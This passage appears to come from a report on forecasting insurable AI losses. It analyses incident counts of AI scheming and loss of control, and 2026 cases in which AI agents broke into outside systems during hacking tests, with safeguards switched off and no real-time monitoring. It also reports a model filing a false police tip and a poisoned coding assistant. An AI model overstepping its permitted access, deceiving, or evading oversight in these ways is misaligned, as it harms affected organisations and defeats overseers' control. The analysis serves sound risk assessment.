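
The forecasters also had better data than an AI insurer has. Official records give a date and medical cause for almost every death, so forecasters could see how many of the excess deaths were due to the virus. Even so, they needed several years and a good deal of judgement to decide how much of the shock would last.

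### The Observatory's incident counts

The most prominent series with a jump in it comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs in London with British government funding. It searches X for posts with screenshots or transcripts in which an AI system appears to act against its user's intentions or conceal what it is doing. One language model screens the posts, and a second scores the evidence from 0 to 9. After removing duplicates, the researchers count everything that scores at least 5.

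*Scheming in the wild* reports 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. The monthly count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. Growing interest therefore seems to account for only part of the increase. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves a factor of 2.9 for everything else, including wider use of agents, a higher failure rate and better evidence in the posts.

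A change in reporting is a serious possibility because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest score that qualifies. If users had learned to post fuller transcripts, cases that would once have scored 4 would have entered the count without any change in how AI systems behaved. The researchers say they can't distinguish a change in the systems from more use or a change in reporting.

The summer figures come from press coverage and are less well documented. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June. Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, an unsigned summary, gives 306 incidents and an increase of 93.67%, which implies 158 in June. Converting the counts to daily rates makes the periods comparable.

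| Period | Days | Incidents | Incidents per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 32 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 13 November to 8 February | 88 | 314 | 3.6 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 32 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 30 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 31 | 306 | 9.9 |

July's daily incident rate was no higher than late winter's, despite the title of the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, an automatically generated summary of news reports. The doubling from June looks dramatic because June's rate was low.

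The series looks closer to a jump in February than to steady growth. An increase from 2.0 to 10.0 incidents a day in about 120 days means doubling every 52 days. At that pace, the 88 days in the middle would have had about 420 incidents instead of 314, so much of the rise came late. Extending the curve in March would have produced a forecast of about 2,000 incidents for July, more than six times the number recorded. The tests in *Scheming in the wild* leave very little doubt that the last month differed from the first, but comparing two months can't show what happened between them or what comes next.

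Several explanations fit the February jump. New agentic models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google came out that month, and OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, had been available since November. But the researchers list at least one major release in every month from November to March except January. A jump in almost any month would therefore have followed a release, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the new models behaved worse.

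A burst of reporting could well explain July's rise. In the middle of the month, news emerged that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and users who had read about it may have been quicker to notice and post about their own agents. The Observatory's count depends on users doing this, as Eastern Eye explains, and most of this year's posts came from software developers. Daily counts could test this explanation. If publicity caused the rise, it should start after 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and the number of screened posts should rise with it.

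A second database, the AI Incident Database, added 148 incidents from May to July, about 49 a month, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). The three-month total doesn't show whether incidents jumped in July, and it counts incidents by the date editors added them, not the date they happened.

The Observatory would record about 1,900 incidents over the following year at June's rate, or about 3,700 at July's. Unlike the invented record, this series has already had one surge that faded, so the lower figure deserves more weight than it would if July's surge had been the first. Comparing months also assumes that the Observatory did not change its search terms or scoring model after March.

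### The intrusions by AI agents in 2026

Between July and September 2026, four AI companies or their victims disclosed that agents had broken into other organisations' systems without authorisation. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists these cases by announcement date, which makes them look like a sudden wave that began in July. Sorting them by intrusion date shows a different pattern.

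| Case | When it happened | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models, three organisations | April onwards | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | 18 September | About 4 months |
| OpenAI agent, Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | 98 days |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | July | 16 July | About two weeks at most |

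The April date comes from *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Meta disclosed a fifth case on 5 August, but the timeline has no date for the intrusion itself. The number of affected organisations disclosed was zero up to June, four in July, one in August and four in September, but at least five of the nine intrusions happened before July.

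Reports of failed attempts are similarly delayed. The research lab Transluce found that AI agents had tried to get into a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June, and it told the government on 28 September. The attempts resembled activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce couldn't confidently attribute them to the company.

Publicity explains the timing of the disclosures well. Anthropic searched 141,006 past test runs and announced its three cases nine days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion. Google confirmed its own after questions from *The Wall Street Journal*. AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, an opinion piece, argues that such coverage distorts the public's view of the risk because the many times AI systems work normally never make the news. That is a fair objection to counting headlines, but publicity in July can only have revealed the intrusions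 in April, May and June, not caused them.

Anthropic's search also provides a denominator, which most of these cases lack. IST reports that the three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. The rate must have been higher among runs that could reach the internet, since the others couldn't have reached an outside organisation.

Shared test set-ups explain much of the clustering. Anthropic, Google, Meta and, in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI were all testing their models' hacking abilities when the intrusions happened. According to Associated Press, the security company Irregular ran the tests for Google and Meta, and its spokesperson linked Meta's case to the same test environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Eight of the nine intrusions came from tests that were supposed to be harmless, and at least four of those eight seem to have the same cause. An insurer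 that counted causes instead of victims would record three or four events, depending on whether Google's case also had that cause.

The forecast depends heavily on whether we count intrusions or their independent causes. If all nine intrusions fell in the four months from April to July, the rate was 27 a year, with a 95% range of 12 to 51. Four independent causes in the same period would give a rate of 12 a year, with a range of 3 to 31, and each cause could affect several organisations. Both rates are probably biased upwards because the period starts with the first known case, but they also omit undiscovered intrusions.

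Even with the shared set-ups, the **new models** can't easily be dismissed as a cause. IST notes that, by OpenAI's own account, earlier models had met the same weakness in the company's test environment and stopped trying. If so, the weakness alone was not enough, and something about the newer models also mattered. IST, writing on 6 August about cases from OpenAI and Anthropic only, asks whether the leading developers have crossed a shared capability threshold. Google's later disclosure shows that the behaviour isn't limited to those two companies, but it supports a threshold less than a fully independent case would, because Irregular ran those tests too.

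Some of the evidence comes from outside hacking tests. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes six cases of unexpected behaviour that OpenAI published together in September, the earliest discovered on 25 May. In two of them, a model took an unauthorised action while answering a routine factual question, so repairing the test environments would not have prevented either.

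These explanations are compatible, because an intrusion needed several things to go wrong together. IST lists three conditions that its cases shared: developers had switched off some safeguards, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. In the three-factor formula from an earlier section, an accidental route to the internet creates dangerous occasions, a more capable or persistent model is more likely to do harm on each one, and switching off safeguards makes that harm less likely to be stopped.

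The three factors should change differently over time. Correcting the test environment removes its contribution, so that part of the shock should be a temporary pulse. Greater capability is more likely to cause a lasting level shift, since developers rarely go back to weaker models. The tendency to persist could rise or fall. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to take destructive actions of the kind one of its models attempted during a British government test in the summer, though it is reporting on its own products. A reasonable forecast would therefore assume fewer intrusions from hacking tests and no reduction, for now, in unauthorised actions by agents in ordinary use.

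Changes in reporting will make that forecast hard to check. OpenAI used to collect several cases before publishing them, but in September it promised to release reports sooner, even when it hasn't fully fixed the behaviour. On 10 October, a new White House task force told AI companies to report cases of agents escaping control to the federal authorities immediately, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. Both changes should shorten reporting delays and raise the share of cases that become known, so recorded intrusions could increase in late 2026 even if agents cause fewer of them.

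Faster disclosure can't shorten the time a company takes to notice an incident. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. The company discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October, according to AI Central. An analyst comparing the months before and after the October instruction should record the dates each case occurred, was discovered and was disclosed, and adjust the figures for the latest months to account for intrusions that companies have yet to find.

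## Estimating catastrophic losses that have never occurred

In this invented example, the insurer recorded 24 losses above $1 million in 24 months but no catastrophe, meaning a single failure that costs more than $1 billion. Assuming exponential growth and a tail index of 1, the insurer would expect about 0.05 catastrophes next year, but this estimate holds only if catastrophes are larger versions of ordinary failures. If they have different causes from ordinary failures, the only direct evidence about them is that none has happened.

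### What a clean record proves

If catastrophes follow a Poisson process and the expected number over the past 24 months was Λ, the probability of seeing no catastrophes in that period is e^(−Λ). This probability falls to 5% when Λ = −log 0.05, so the 95% upper bound on Λ is about 3.0.

A bound for the next 12 months also requires an assumption about the trend. The bound equals 3.0 times the area under the rate curve for the next 12 months, divided by the area for the past 24 months.

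If the rate is constant, the ratio of the future area to the past area is 12/24, and the bound is 3.0 × 12/24 = 1.5. If the rate doubles every eight months, it is proportional to 2^(t/8), with t in months. The past area is proportional to 2³ − 1 = 7 and the future area to 2^4.5 − 2³ = 14.6, so the bound is 3.0 × 14.6/7 = 6.3. If the rate halves every eight months, the past area is proportional to 1 − 2^(−3) = 0.875 and the future area to 2^(−3) − 2^(−4.5) = 0.081, so the bound is 0.28.

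The same clean record therefore gives bounds that differ by a factor of 23, and we can't tell from it which trend is right. Even the lowest bound allows a 24% chance of at least one catastrophe in the year. With a constant rate, the insurer would need 600 clean years to bring the bound down to 0.005 a year, roughly the level that matters for a 1-in-200 loss.

A Bayesian analyst can calculate a probability instead of a bound, but the result depends on the prior. The table compares a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, with the half-failure prior from an earlier section.

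| Assumed trend | 95% upper bound, next 12 months | Chance of a catastrophe, flat prior | Chance of a catastrophe, half-failure prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every eight months | 0.28 | 8% | 4% |
| Constant | 1.5 | 33% | 18% |
| Doubles every eight months | 6.3 | 68% | 43% |

Pooling data across companies helps only if their catastrophes would have separate causes. Three hundred companies that have each gone two years without a catastrophe provide 600 company-years of evidence about accidents that start inside one company. But if they all use the same AI model, they provide only two years of evidence about a defect in that model.

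### Why more testing doesn't solve the problem

Engineers met this limit when they began using software to control aircraft. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

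It is very hard to demonstrate through testing that a catastrophic failure is sufficiently rare. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years on average, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

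Repairing faults and extrapolating the improvement is faster but still takes too long. Butler and Finelli took six programs from an earlier experiment and extrapolated the decline in each one's failure rate. For one of them, programmers would have to remove about 17 faults to reach one failure per billion hours. Finding the last of these would take 42 years, even if tests ran 1,000 times faster than real operation. The times for the other programs ranged from 19 to 66 years. All these figures assume that the program handles only one input a minute.

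Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They add that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make the system. They think confidence in a repair can come only from running the software for a long time without a failure caused by that repair.

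All of this assumes that the failure probability stays the same between repairs. Butler and Finelli note that if it also changes with time, testers would have to estimate it separately for each point in time, which takes even more testing. An AI developer that updates its model every few months faces this problem.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

If testing can't settle the question, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Conservative Bayesian inference limits the damage from a badly chosen prior. The analyst states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the worst result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives this worst case exactly for software that handles a series of independent requests.

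A version of their calculation works for the insurer. Suppose that an analyst is 90% sure that the rate is no more than one catastrophe a century, and has no view about how high it might be otherwise. After two clean years, the lowest possible chance of a third is the minimum over x of

[0.9e^(−0.03) + 0.1e^(−3x)] / [0.9e^(−0.02) + 0.1e^(−2x)]

where x is the yearly rate in the doubtful 10% of cases. The minimum is at x = 0.43, or about one catastrophe every 2.3 years, and gives a 2.5% chance of a catastrophe next year. A higher rate would be more dangerous, but two clean years would have made it less believable. Before the clean record, the worst case was 10.9%.

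The trend matters less here than it did for the simple bound. If the analyst is 90% sure that next year's expected count is at most 0.01, the worst case is 5.1% when the rate doubles every eight months and 1.3% when it halves every eight months. The result depends heavily on the stated confidence. With a constant rate, lowering the confidence from 90% to 50% raises the worst case from 2.5% to 11.5%. The method makes the analyst's assumption explicit, but the assumption still needs justification.

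The result is also not conservative in every respect. Salako and Muhammad point out that the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another, and that the result depends on the statistical model. Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, make claims dangerously optimistic. Tests of an AI model are often variations on a few basic prompts, so their results are likely to be correlated.

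An analyst can reuse the old version's failure-free record by **claiming that the new version is no worse**. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies this idea to self-driving vehicles moved to a new operating environment. In its example, the assessor starts with 80% confidence in the vehicle's reliability and 90% confidence that the new environment is no worse. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new environment, confidence in the vehicle's reliability is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old environment raises it to 89.9%, but further old scenarios have almost no effect.

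Doubt about whether a new version is as safe as the old one limits how far the old version's clean record can lower the new version's estimated risk. If there is a 10% chance that the new version is worse, the old version's record can't reduce that chance. This doubt should be large for a more capable AI model, because it may cause harm that its predecessor could not.

Aircraft makers limit how much they have to prove at once. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), an aircraft type may eventually make 100 million flights or more, but might make only 1,000 test flights before certification. Regulators can't get evidence for the whole lifetime, so they need confidence only in, say, the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Six months without a failure then provide evidence for operating a larger fleet over the next six. *The Impact of Operational-Data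 Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach for self-driving cars.

An AI developer can also release a model to a few customers first. But the argument for aircraft starts with some confidence that the software has no relevant faults, which is hard to justify for a language model. It also requires the system to stay the same between stages. If the developer replaces the model every six months, each stage starts with almost no evidence about the new model.

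### Near misses and event trees

A near miss is an event that could have become a catastrophe but didn't. Suppose that the insurer's customers report 20 cases in 24 months in which an agent broke into an outside system, or ten a year. An event tree follows such a case through each safeguard that could still stop it. If monitoring misses 20% of break-ins, access controls then fail in 5% of cases and emergency shutdown in 10%, the expected number of catastrophes is

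10 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.01 a year

This is far below the bound of 1.5 from the clean record, but the improvement comes from the safeguards' failure probabilities, not from the near misses. In a Poisson model, the number of near misses is independent of the number of catastrophes. Without evidence about the safeguards, 20 near misses are compatible with any catastrophe rate that the clean record allows.

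The multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If one break-in in 50 disables all three at once, the expected number rises from 0.01 to 0.21 a year. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three separately written programs vote on each output, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of error every second. If errors are independent, the system has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%, and proving independence would take as much testing as proving the reliability of the whole system. In the intrusions by AI agents in 2026, developers had switched off some safeguards and nobody was monitoring in real time, so independence would have been a poor assumption.

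An event tree also omits paths that nobody thought of, which is why nuclear plant studies underestimated losses from events that began outside the plant. Near misses can reveal some of these paths and help the insurer estimate the trend. If break-ins double every eight months while detection and the safeguards stay the same, the insurer has a reason to use the bound of 6.3 instead of 1.5.

### Extrapolating from tests to rare failures

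Safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model answers billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to bridge part of that gap. A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that produced a harmless answer in a test may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. The researchers call this chance the elicitation probability, p, and measure it for every test query.

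They then use extreme value theory to extrapolate the highest values. For each query they calculate a score, −log(−log p). If the scores have the kind of tail the method assumes, the score of the worst query among n rises linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a probability p of one in a million of eliciting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Between the two, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 has a probability of 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 has a probability of 1.7%. A developer that tested only 1,000 queries would probably have seen no harmful answers.

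The main experiments tested requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used small samples to predict the highest elicitation probability in larger ones. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sample size and model, 72% were that close.

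The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude across all settings, or about 50-fold. If 72% of them were off by one order of magnitude or less, the rest must have been off by an average of at least 3.5, which is more than 3,000-fold. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries.

The method also worked when models chose between two actions in multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying themselves elsewhere. Its forecast probabilities were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The researchers caution that answers to such questions may not match what a model does in open-ended tasks.

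The study's largest forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as its tests. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would require extrapolating by a factor of a million. The test queries and the later ones also came from the same source, so the results don't show what happens when attackers adapt or customers find new uses. An insurer would still need an event tree to estimate how often a harmful answer leads to a loss above $1 billion.

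### Comparable technologies and expert judgement

An analyst can also borrow a rate from a technology with a longer record, but has to decide what to count as the equivalent unit in AI. Nuclear power has had about 0.003 events per reactor per year that cost more than $20 million. That rate gives 0.015 events a year if each of five leading AI developers counts as a reactor, and 0.9 if each of 300 companies that use AI agents does. The nuclear data don't show which estimate is closer to the true rate.

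Comparisons are more useful for showing how a loss could spread. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, insurers became concerned about cyber losses under property and other policies that didn't mention them. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* predicts that AI losses will appear in older policies in the same way. An insurer can use that precedent to identify which of its policies would pay after an AI catastrophe, even if it can't estimate how likely one is.

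Expert judgement can combine such comparisons with technical knowledge that isn't in any database. In a structured exercise, experts answer separately, give ranges and reasons, and revise their answers after discussion. The statistician Roger Cooke added a calibration test in which experts also answer questions whose answers the analyst already knows. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth for only 12 of 20 such questions. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 2,400 attempts, so the analyst would give this expert's estimates little weight.

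An expert's good calibration on ordinary questions is weak evidence that their probabilities for rare events are accurate. If an expert assigned a probability of one in 1,000 to each of 3,000 independent events and none happened, that would be just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the true frequency was no higher than one in 1,000. The same limit applies when estimating a failure rate from a record with no failures. No expert on AI catastrophes has a track record that long.

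The cases described earlier give mixed evidence. Early nuclear insurers judged the rate of serious incidents fairly well, but human and simulated experts' estimates for AI-assisted cyberattacks sometimes differed more than tenfold.

The estimate also depends on how the analyst combines the experts' answers. If five experts give yearly probabilities of 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.1% and the average is 2.2%. The average is the right choice if the analyst thinks each expert is equally likely to be correct, but it depends almost entirely on the most pessimistic expert's answer.

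### Separating the scenarios from the estimates

Someone has to imagine a catastrophe before experts can estimate its probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the main obstacle in AI. A new drug may damage the liver more often than expected, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like, whereas many possible AI catastrophes have never been described.

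One proposed model for such estimates is a US government programme for terrorism insurance. In one exercise, it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The instructions gave the size of the bomb, the amount of caesium and the wind direction. No such attack had happened, but the insurers could work out which of their policies it would affect.

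Carpenter and colleagues want a permanent process of this kind for AI:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, a non-profit or an insurer, writes a detailed account of one catastrophe, including the actors and the sequence of events.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates its probability over a stated period and the loss if it happens.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for catastrophes that have already occurred.
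4. The agency combines both sets of estimates, publishes the result with the scenario, and starts again with a new one.

The separation is meant to keep a scenario's vividness from raising its estimated probability. Writers can imagine freely because they don't set the probabilities, and underwriters can give a frightening scenario a probability close to zero. This fails if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, because a single exaggerated estimate could then push the total high enough for a regulator to ban or delay a technology. Carpenter and colleagues find this more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute the exaggerated one.

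The combined estimate adds imagined events to observed ones:

expected yearly loss = λ_O × ξ_O + λ_I × ξ_I

Suppose an insurer has seen no catastrophe, and underwriters price three separate scenarios: a $500 million loss with a 1% chance per year, a $5 billion loss with a 0.2% chance, and a $20 billion loss with a 0.05% chance. These add $5 million, $10 million and $10 million to the expected annual loss, for a total of $25 million. An analyst who relied only on the record would estimate zero, and one who informally accounted for 40% of the imagined risk would estimate $10 million.

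Carpenter and colleagues prove that leaving out imagined events biases the estimate downwards, but they measure the bias against their own combined estimate, not against the true risk. Their model also assumes that underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero. If underwriters consistently exaggerate, adding imagined events could make the estimate worse. Their paper is theoretical and has no data on how accurate such estimates are, and they say that the best way to find out whether the process is useful is to try it.

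Scenarios can also overlap. A bomb at one street corner on one morning has almost no chance of happening exactly as described, so in practice underwriters must price a whole class of similar events. If scenario writers produce ten versions of the same attack, adding all ten estimates would count the class ten times. The paper's formulas don't resolve this, because they add the estimates within a category in one place and average them in another.

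The basic model assumes that each kind of catastrophe has a constant rate. An extension covers **emerging risks**, which become possible at different times. If risk k began at time t_k and has caused N_k events by time T, its estimated rate is

λ_k = N_k / (T − t_k)

For example, if a new capability made a certain kind of attack possible six months ago and one attack has followed, the estimated rate is two a year. Dividing by the full 24 months of the record would give 0.5. The same correction raises the upper bound for a risk that has caused no losses yet. If the risk began six months ago, the 95% upper bound on the expected number of events in the next 12 months is 6.0, compared with 1.5 if the full 24 months were used.

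However, each rate stays constant once its risk has begun, so the extension doesn't cover a risk that grows with use or capability. The underwriters could help by estimating each scenario's probability for several future periods and stating how much use they assume in each.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. Real attacks may come in bursts, writers tend to imagine events like those they already know, and nobody will think of some catastrophes. Publishing scenarios could also help attackers, or let a misaligned AI system choose actions that its overseers haven't prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret, though this would make it harder for others to check the estimates.

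### Can such events have probabilities at all?

The reinsurer Gen Re argued in August 2026 that nobody can estimate the probability of much of the AI and cyber tail. It illustrates this with two urns of 20 marbles each. One has a single amber marble, so the chance of drawing amber is 1 in 20. The other is frosted glass, so nobody can tell how many of its marbles are amber. A model will produce a probability for the second urn too, but in Gen Re's view that figure only reflects the modeller's assumption.

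Gen Re gives the example of an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, which bring in $150 million in premiums and $50 million in expected ordinary claims. Each policy pays up to $2 million. Software teams at 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and an attacker corrupts its model so that it inserts a hidden vulnerability into their code. Gen Re says the probability of such an attack is impossible to estimate, but the largest possible payment is simple to calculate, at 4,000 × $2 million = $8 billion. If the contract limits payments for such shared failures to $100,000 per policy, the maximum falls to $400 million.

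The opposing view goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who in the 1920s and 1930s treated probabilities as the odds at which a person is willing to bet. On this view, if the insurer sells the policies, it acts as though the shared failure is unlikely enough for them to be profitable, even if it declines to estimate the probability. After ordinary claims, it has $100 million left from premiums to cover its expenses and the shared failure. If it sells the policies without the special limit, it can expect to make money only if the yearly chance of an $8 billion loss is below 1.25%. With the limit, the yearly chance of the shared failure must be below 25%.

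This reply is right that the insurer must decide, but the decision shows only which side of a threshold the insurer is on, not that it has a precise probability or evidence for one. Daniel Ellsberg, whose urns Gen Re borrows, argued that many people prefer to bet on an urn with a known half-and-half mix of colours over one with an unknown mix, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability of drawing a given colour from the unknown urn can explain that preference for both colours.

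A range of probabilities fits this situation better. Suppose the insurer's experts can defend any yearly probability from 0.1% to 5%. With the special limit, the whole range is below the 25% break-even point, so the insurer can sell the policies without deciding which probability is right. Without the limit, the break-even point of 1.25% falls inside the range, and the decision depends on the true probability, which nobody knows. The insurer should then seek better evidence or change the contract.

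The 1-in-200 loss is even more sensitive to the probability. It includes the full $8 billion if the probability is above 0.5%, but can leave the event out almost entirely if the probability is below that. Reporting only the best estimate would hide this jump, so an insurer should report the capital requirement at both ends of the range.

Worst-case bounds don't require estimating a probability, but they have limits. Gen Re's $400 million figure is for one event, so two in a year could cost twice as much. The figure also depends on the insurer knowing which customers share a supplier. If the insurer missed some of these connections, a single event could affect all 10,000 policies and cost $1 billion. Customers still bear any losses the insurer doesn't pay.

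A developer can limit how many organisations depend on an untested version. If only 200 of the insurer's customers received the assistant's new model at first, a defect in it could cost the insurer at most $400 million, which is the full $2 million on each policy. Unlike the special limit, a staged release would also reduce uninsured losses.

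## Combining the parts into a forecast and testing it

The hypothetical insurer now has several possible trends, an uncertain tail index and a list of possible catastrophes that have never happened. If it used only its best estimate of each, the loss distribution would be too narrow, because it would ignore the chance that several estimates are wrong at once. The insurer can avoid this by simulating the coming year many times, with different assumptions each time.

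### Simulating the coming year

Each run of the simulation follows these steps:

1. Draw a trend model, with probabilities based on how well each model has forecast in the past. For the invented record, these were 52% for exponential growth, 44% for a straight line and 4% for the two constant rates together.
2. Draw the model's parameters, such as its growth rate, from the range that fits the record. Draw a tail index as well.
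3. Draw the growth in use, the dates of model releases and safeguard changes, and the effect of each on the rate per use.
4. Draw any shocks, including defects that harm many customers at once and catastrophes from the experts' scenarios.
5. Add up the failure rate over the year to get the expected number of losses, Λ, then draw the actual number from a Poisson or negative binomial distribution.
6. Draw the size of each loss and apply any policy limits.
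7. Record the total loss, the largest loss and the assumptions behind them.

In one run, the computer might draw growth of 25% a quarter from a current rate of 6 losses a quarter, and a release halfway through the year that halves the rate. The quarterly rates are then 7.5, 9.4, 5.9 and 7.3, so their sum, Λ, is about 30. The computer might then draw 33 losses, the largest costing $41 million. The next run might have a straight-line trend, no release and a defect shared by thousands of customers. After many runs, the share of runs with a loss above $1 billion is the estimated probability of such a loss.

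The analyst should draw each growth rate once per run and keep it for the whole year. Drawing a new one every quarter would let high and low values cancel out, which makes the distribution too narrow. A trend fitted to past losses already includes the average effect of past releases, so step 3 should add only the expected departure from that average. Adding the full effect would count releases twice.

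Estimating the tail takes many simulation runs. Out of 10,000 runs, only about 50 exceed the 1-in-200 loss, and that number varies by about 7 from one set of 10,000 to the next. With a tail index of 1, the estimate of the 1-in-200 loss therefore has an error of roughly 14%. Using 100,000 runs cuts the error to about 4.5%, but doesn't make the assumptions any more accurate.

Flood engineers use simulation for similar reasons. *A risk-based analytical framework for quantifying non-stationary flood risks* (Byun and Hamlet, 2020) presents a "Non-Stationary Monte-Carlo" method for setting infrastructure standards when flood risk is changing.

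### A version that needs no simulation

Without releases, shocks or policy limits, a short formula replaces the simulation. If losses above $1 million follow a power law with tail index α, the probability of at least one loss above x million dollars is

P = 1 − exp(−Λ(1/x)^α)

The table uses the lowest and highest of the insurer's four trend forecasts, 12 losses for a constant rate and 51 for exponential growth.

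| Tail index | Chance of a loss above $1 billion, Λ = 12 | Same, Λ = 51 | 1-in-200 largest loss, Λ = 12 | Same, Λ = 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.3% | 1.3% | $0.65 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 1.0 | 1.2% | 5.0% | $2.4 billion | $10.2 billion |
| 0.8 | 4.7% | 18% | $16.7 billion | $102 billion |

The chance of a $1 billion loss varies about 60-fold across the table, even though every cell is compatible with the same 24 losses.

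The analyst combines these results by weighting each one by how plausible its assumptions are. Suppose the insurer uses the four trend probabilities from step 1 and gives tail indices of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The chance of a loss above $1 billion is then 5.9%, and the 1-in-200 largest loss is $18.6 billion. Putting the average values (Λ = 40 and α = 1) into the formula would give only 4.0% and $8.1 billion. Most of the difference comes from the heaviest tail (α = 0.8), which has a 25% weight but contributes 62% of the chance of a loss above $1 billion.

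Fixing one input at a time shows which of them matters most:

| Assumption held fixed | Chance of a loss above $1 billion |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9% |
| Constant rate, Λ = 12 | 1.8% |
| Exponential growth, Λ = 51 | 7.4% |
| Tail index of 1.2 | 1.0% |
| Tail index of 0.8 | 14.8% |

Learning the true trend could change the estimate by a factor of four, and learning the true tail index could change it by a factor of 15. An insurer worried about $1 billion losses should therefore spend its research budget on severity first. This comparison still understates the uncertainty, because the insurer's record is consistent with tail indices from about 0.6 to 1.4.

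### Losses with a shared cause

The formula treats losses as independent, so it understates the chance of a very large total loss when many customers use the same AI provider. Suppose 5,000 of the insurer's customers use one provider's model, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of a defect in the model. If the losses were independent, about 50 customers would have a loss in a typical year, and the total would exceed about $70 million only once in 200 years. But if a single defect hits all 5,000 at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $5 billion in the other. The expected loss is $50 million a year in both cases.

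Adding this defect to the earlier forecast, with a tail index of 1, gives these results. The insurer counts the defect as one event.

| | Without the shared defect | With the shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an event above $1 billion, Λ = 12 | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 1-in-200 largest event, Λ = 12 | $2.4 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Chance of an event above $1 billion, Λ = 51 | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| 1-in-200 largest event, Λ = 51 | $10.2 billion | $10.2 billion |

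The last row doesn't change because ordinary losses already have a 0.5% chance of exceeding $10.2 billion, and the defect costs less than that. It still raises the chance of an event costing more than $4 billion from 1.3% to 2.3%, so an insurer that looked only at the 1-in-200 figure would miss its effect.

Selling more policies doesn't solve the problem. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, applies insurance mathematics to software subscriptions and notes that if customers are independent, the variation in total cost relative to its average falls with the square root of their number. Four times as many customers would halve it. With a shared failure of probability q, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* shows that the variance of the average loss per policy instead approaches

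q(1 − q) × (average loss with the shared failure − average loss without it)²

In the example, this is a standard deviation of about $99,500 per policy, or about ten times the expected loss of $10,000, and it stays the same no matter how many policies the insurer sells.

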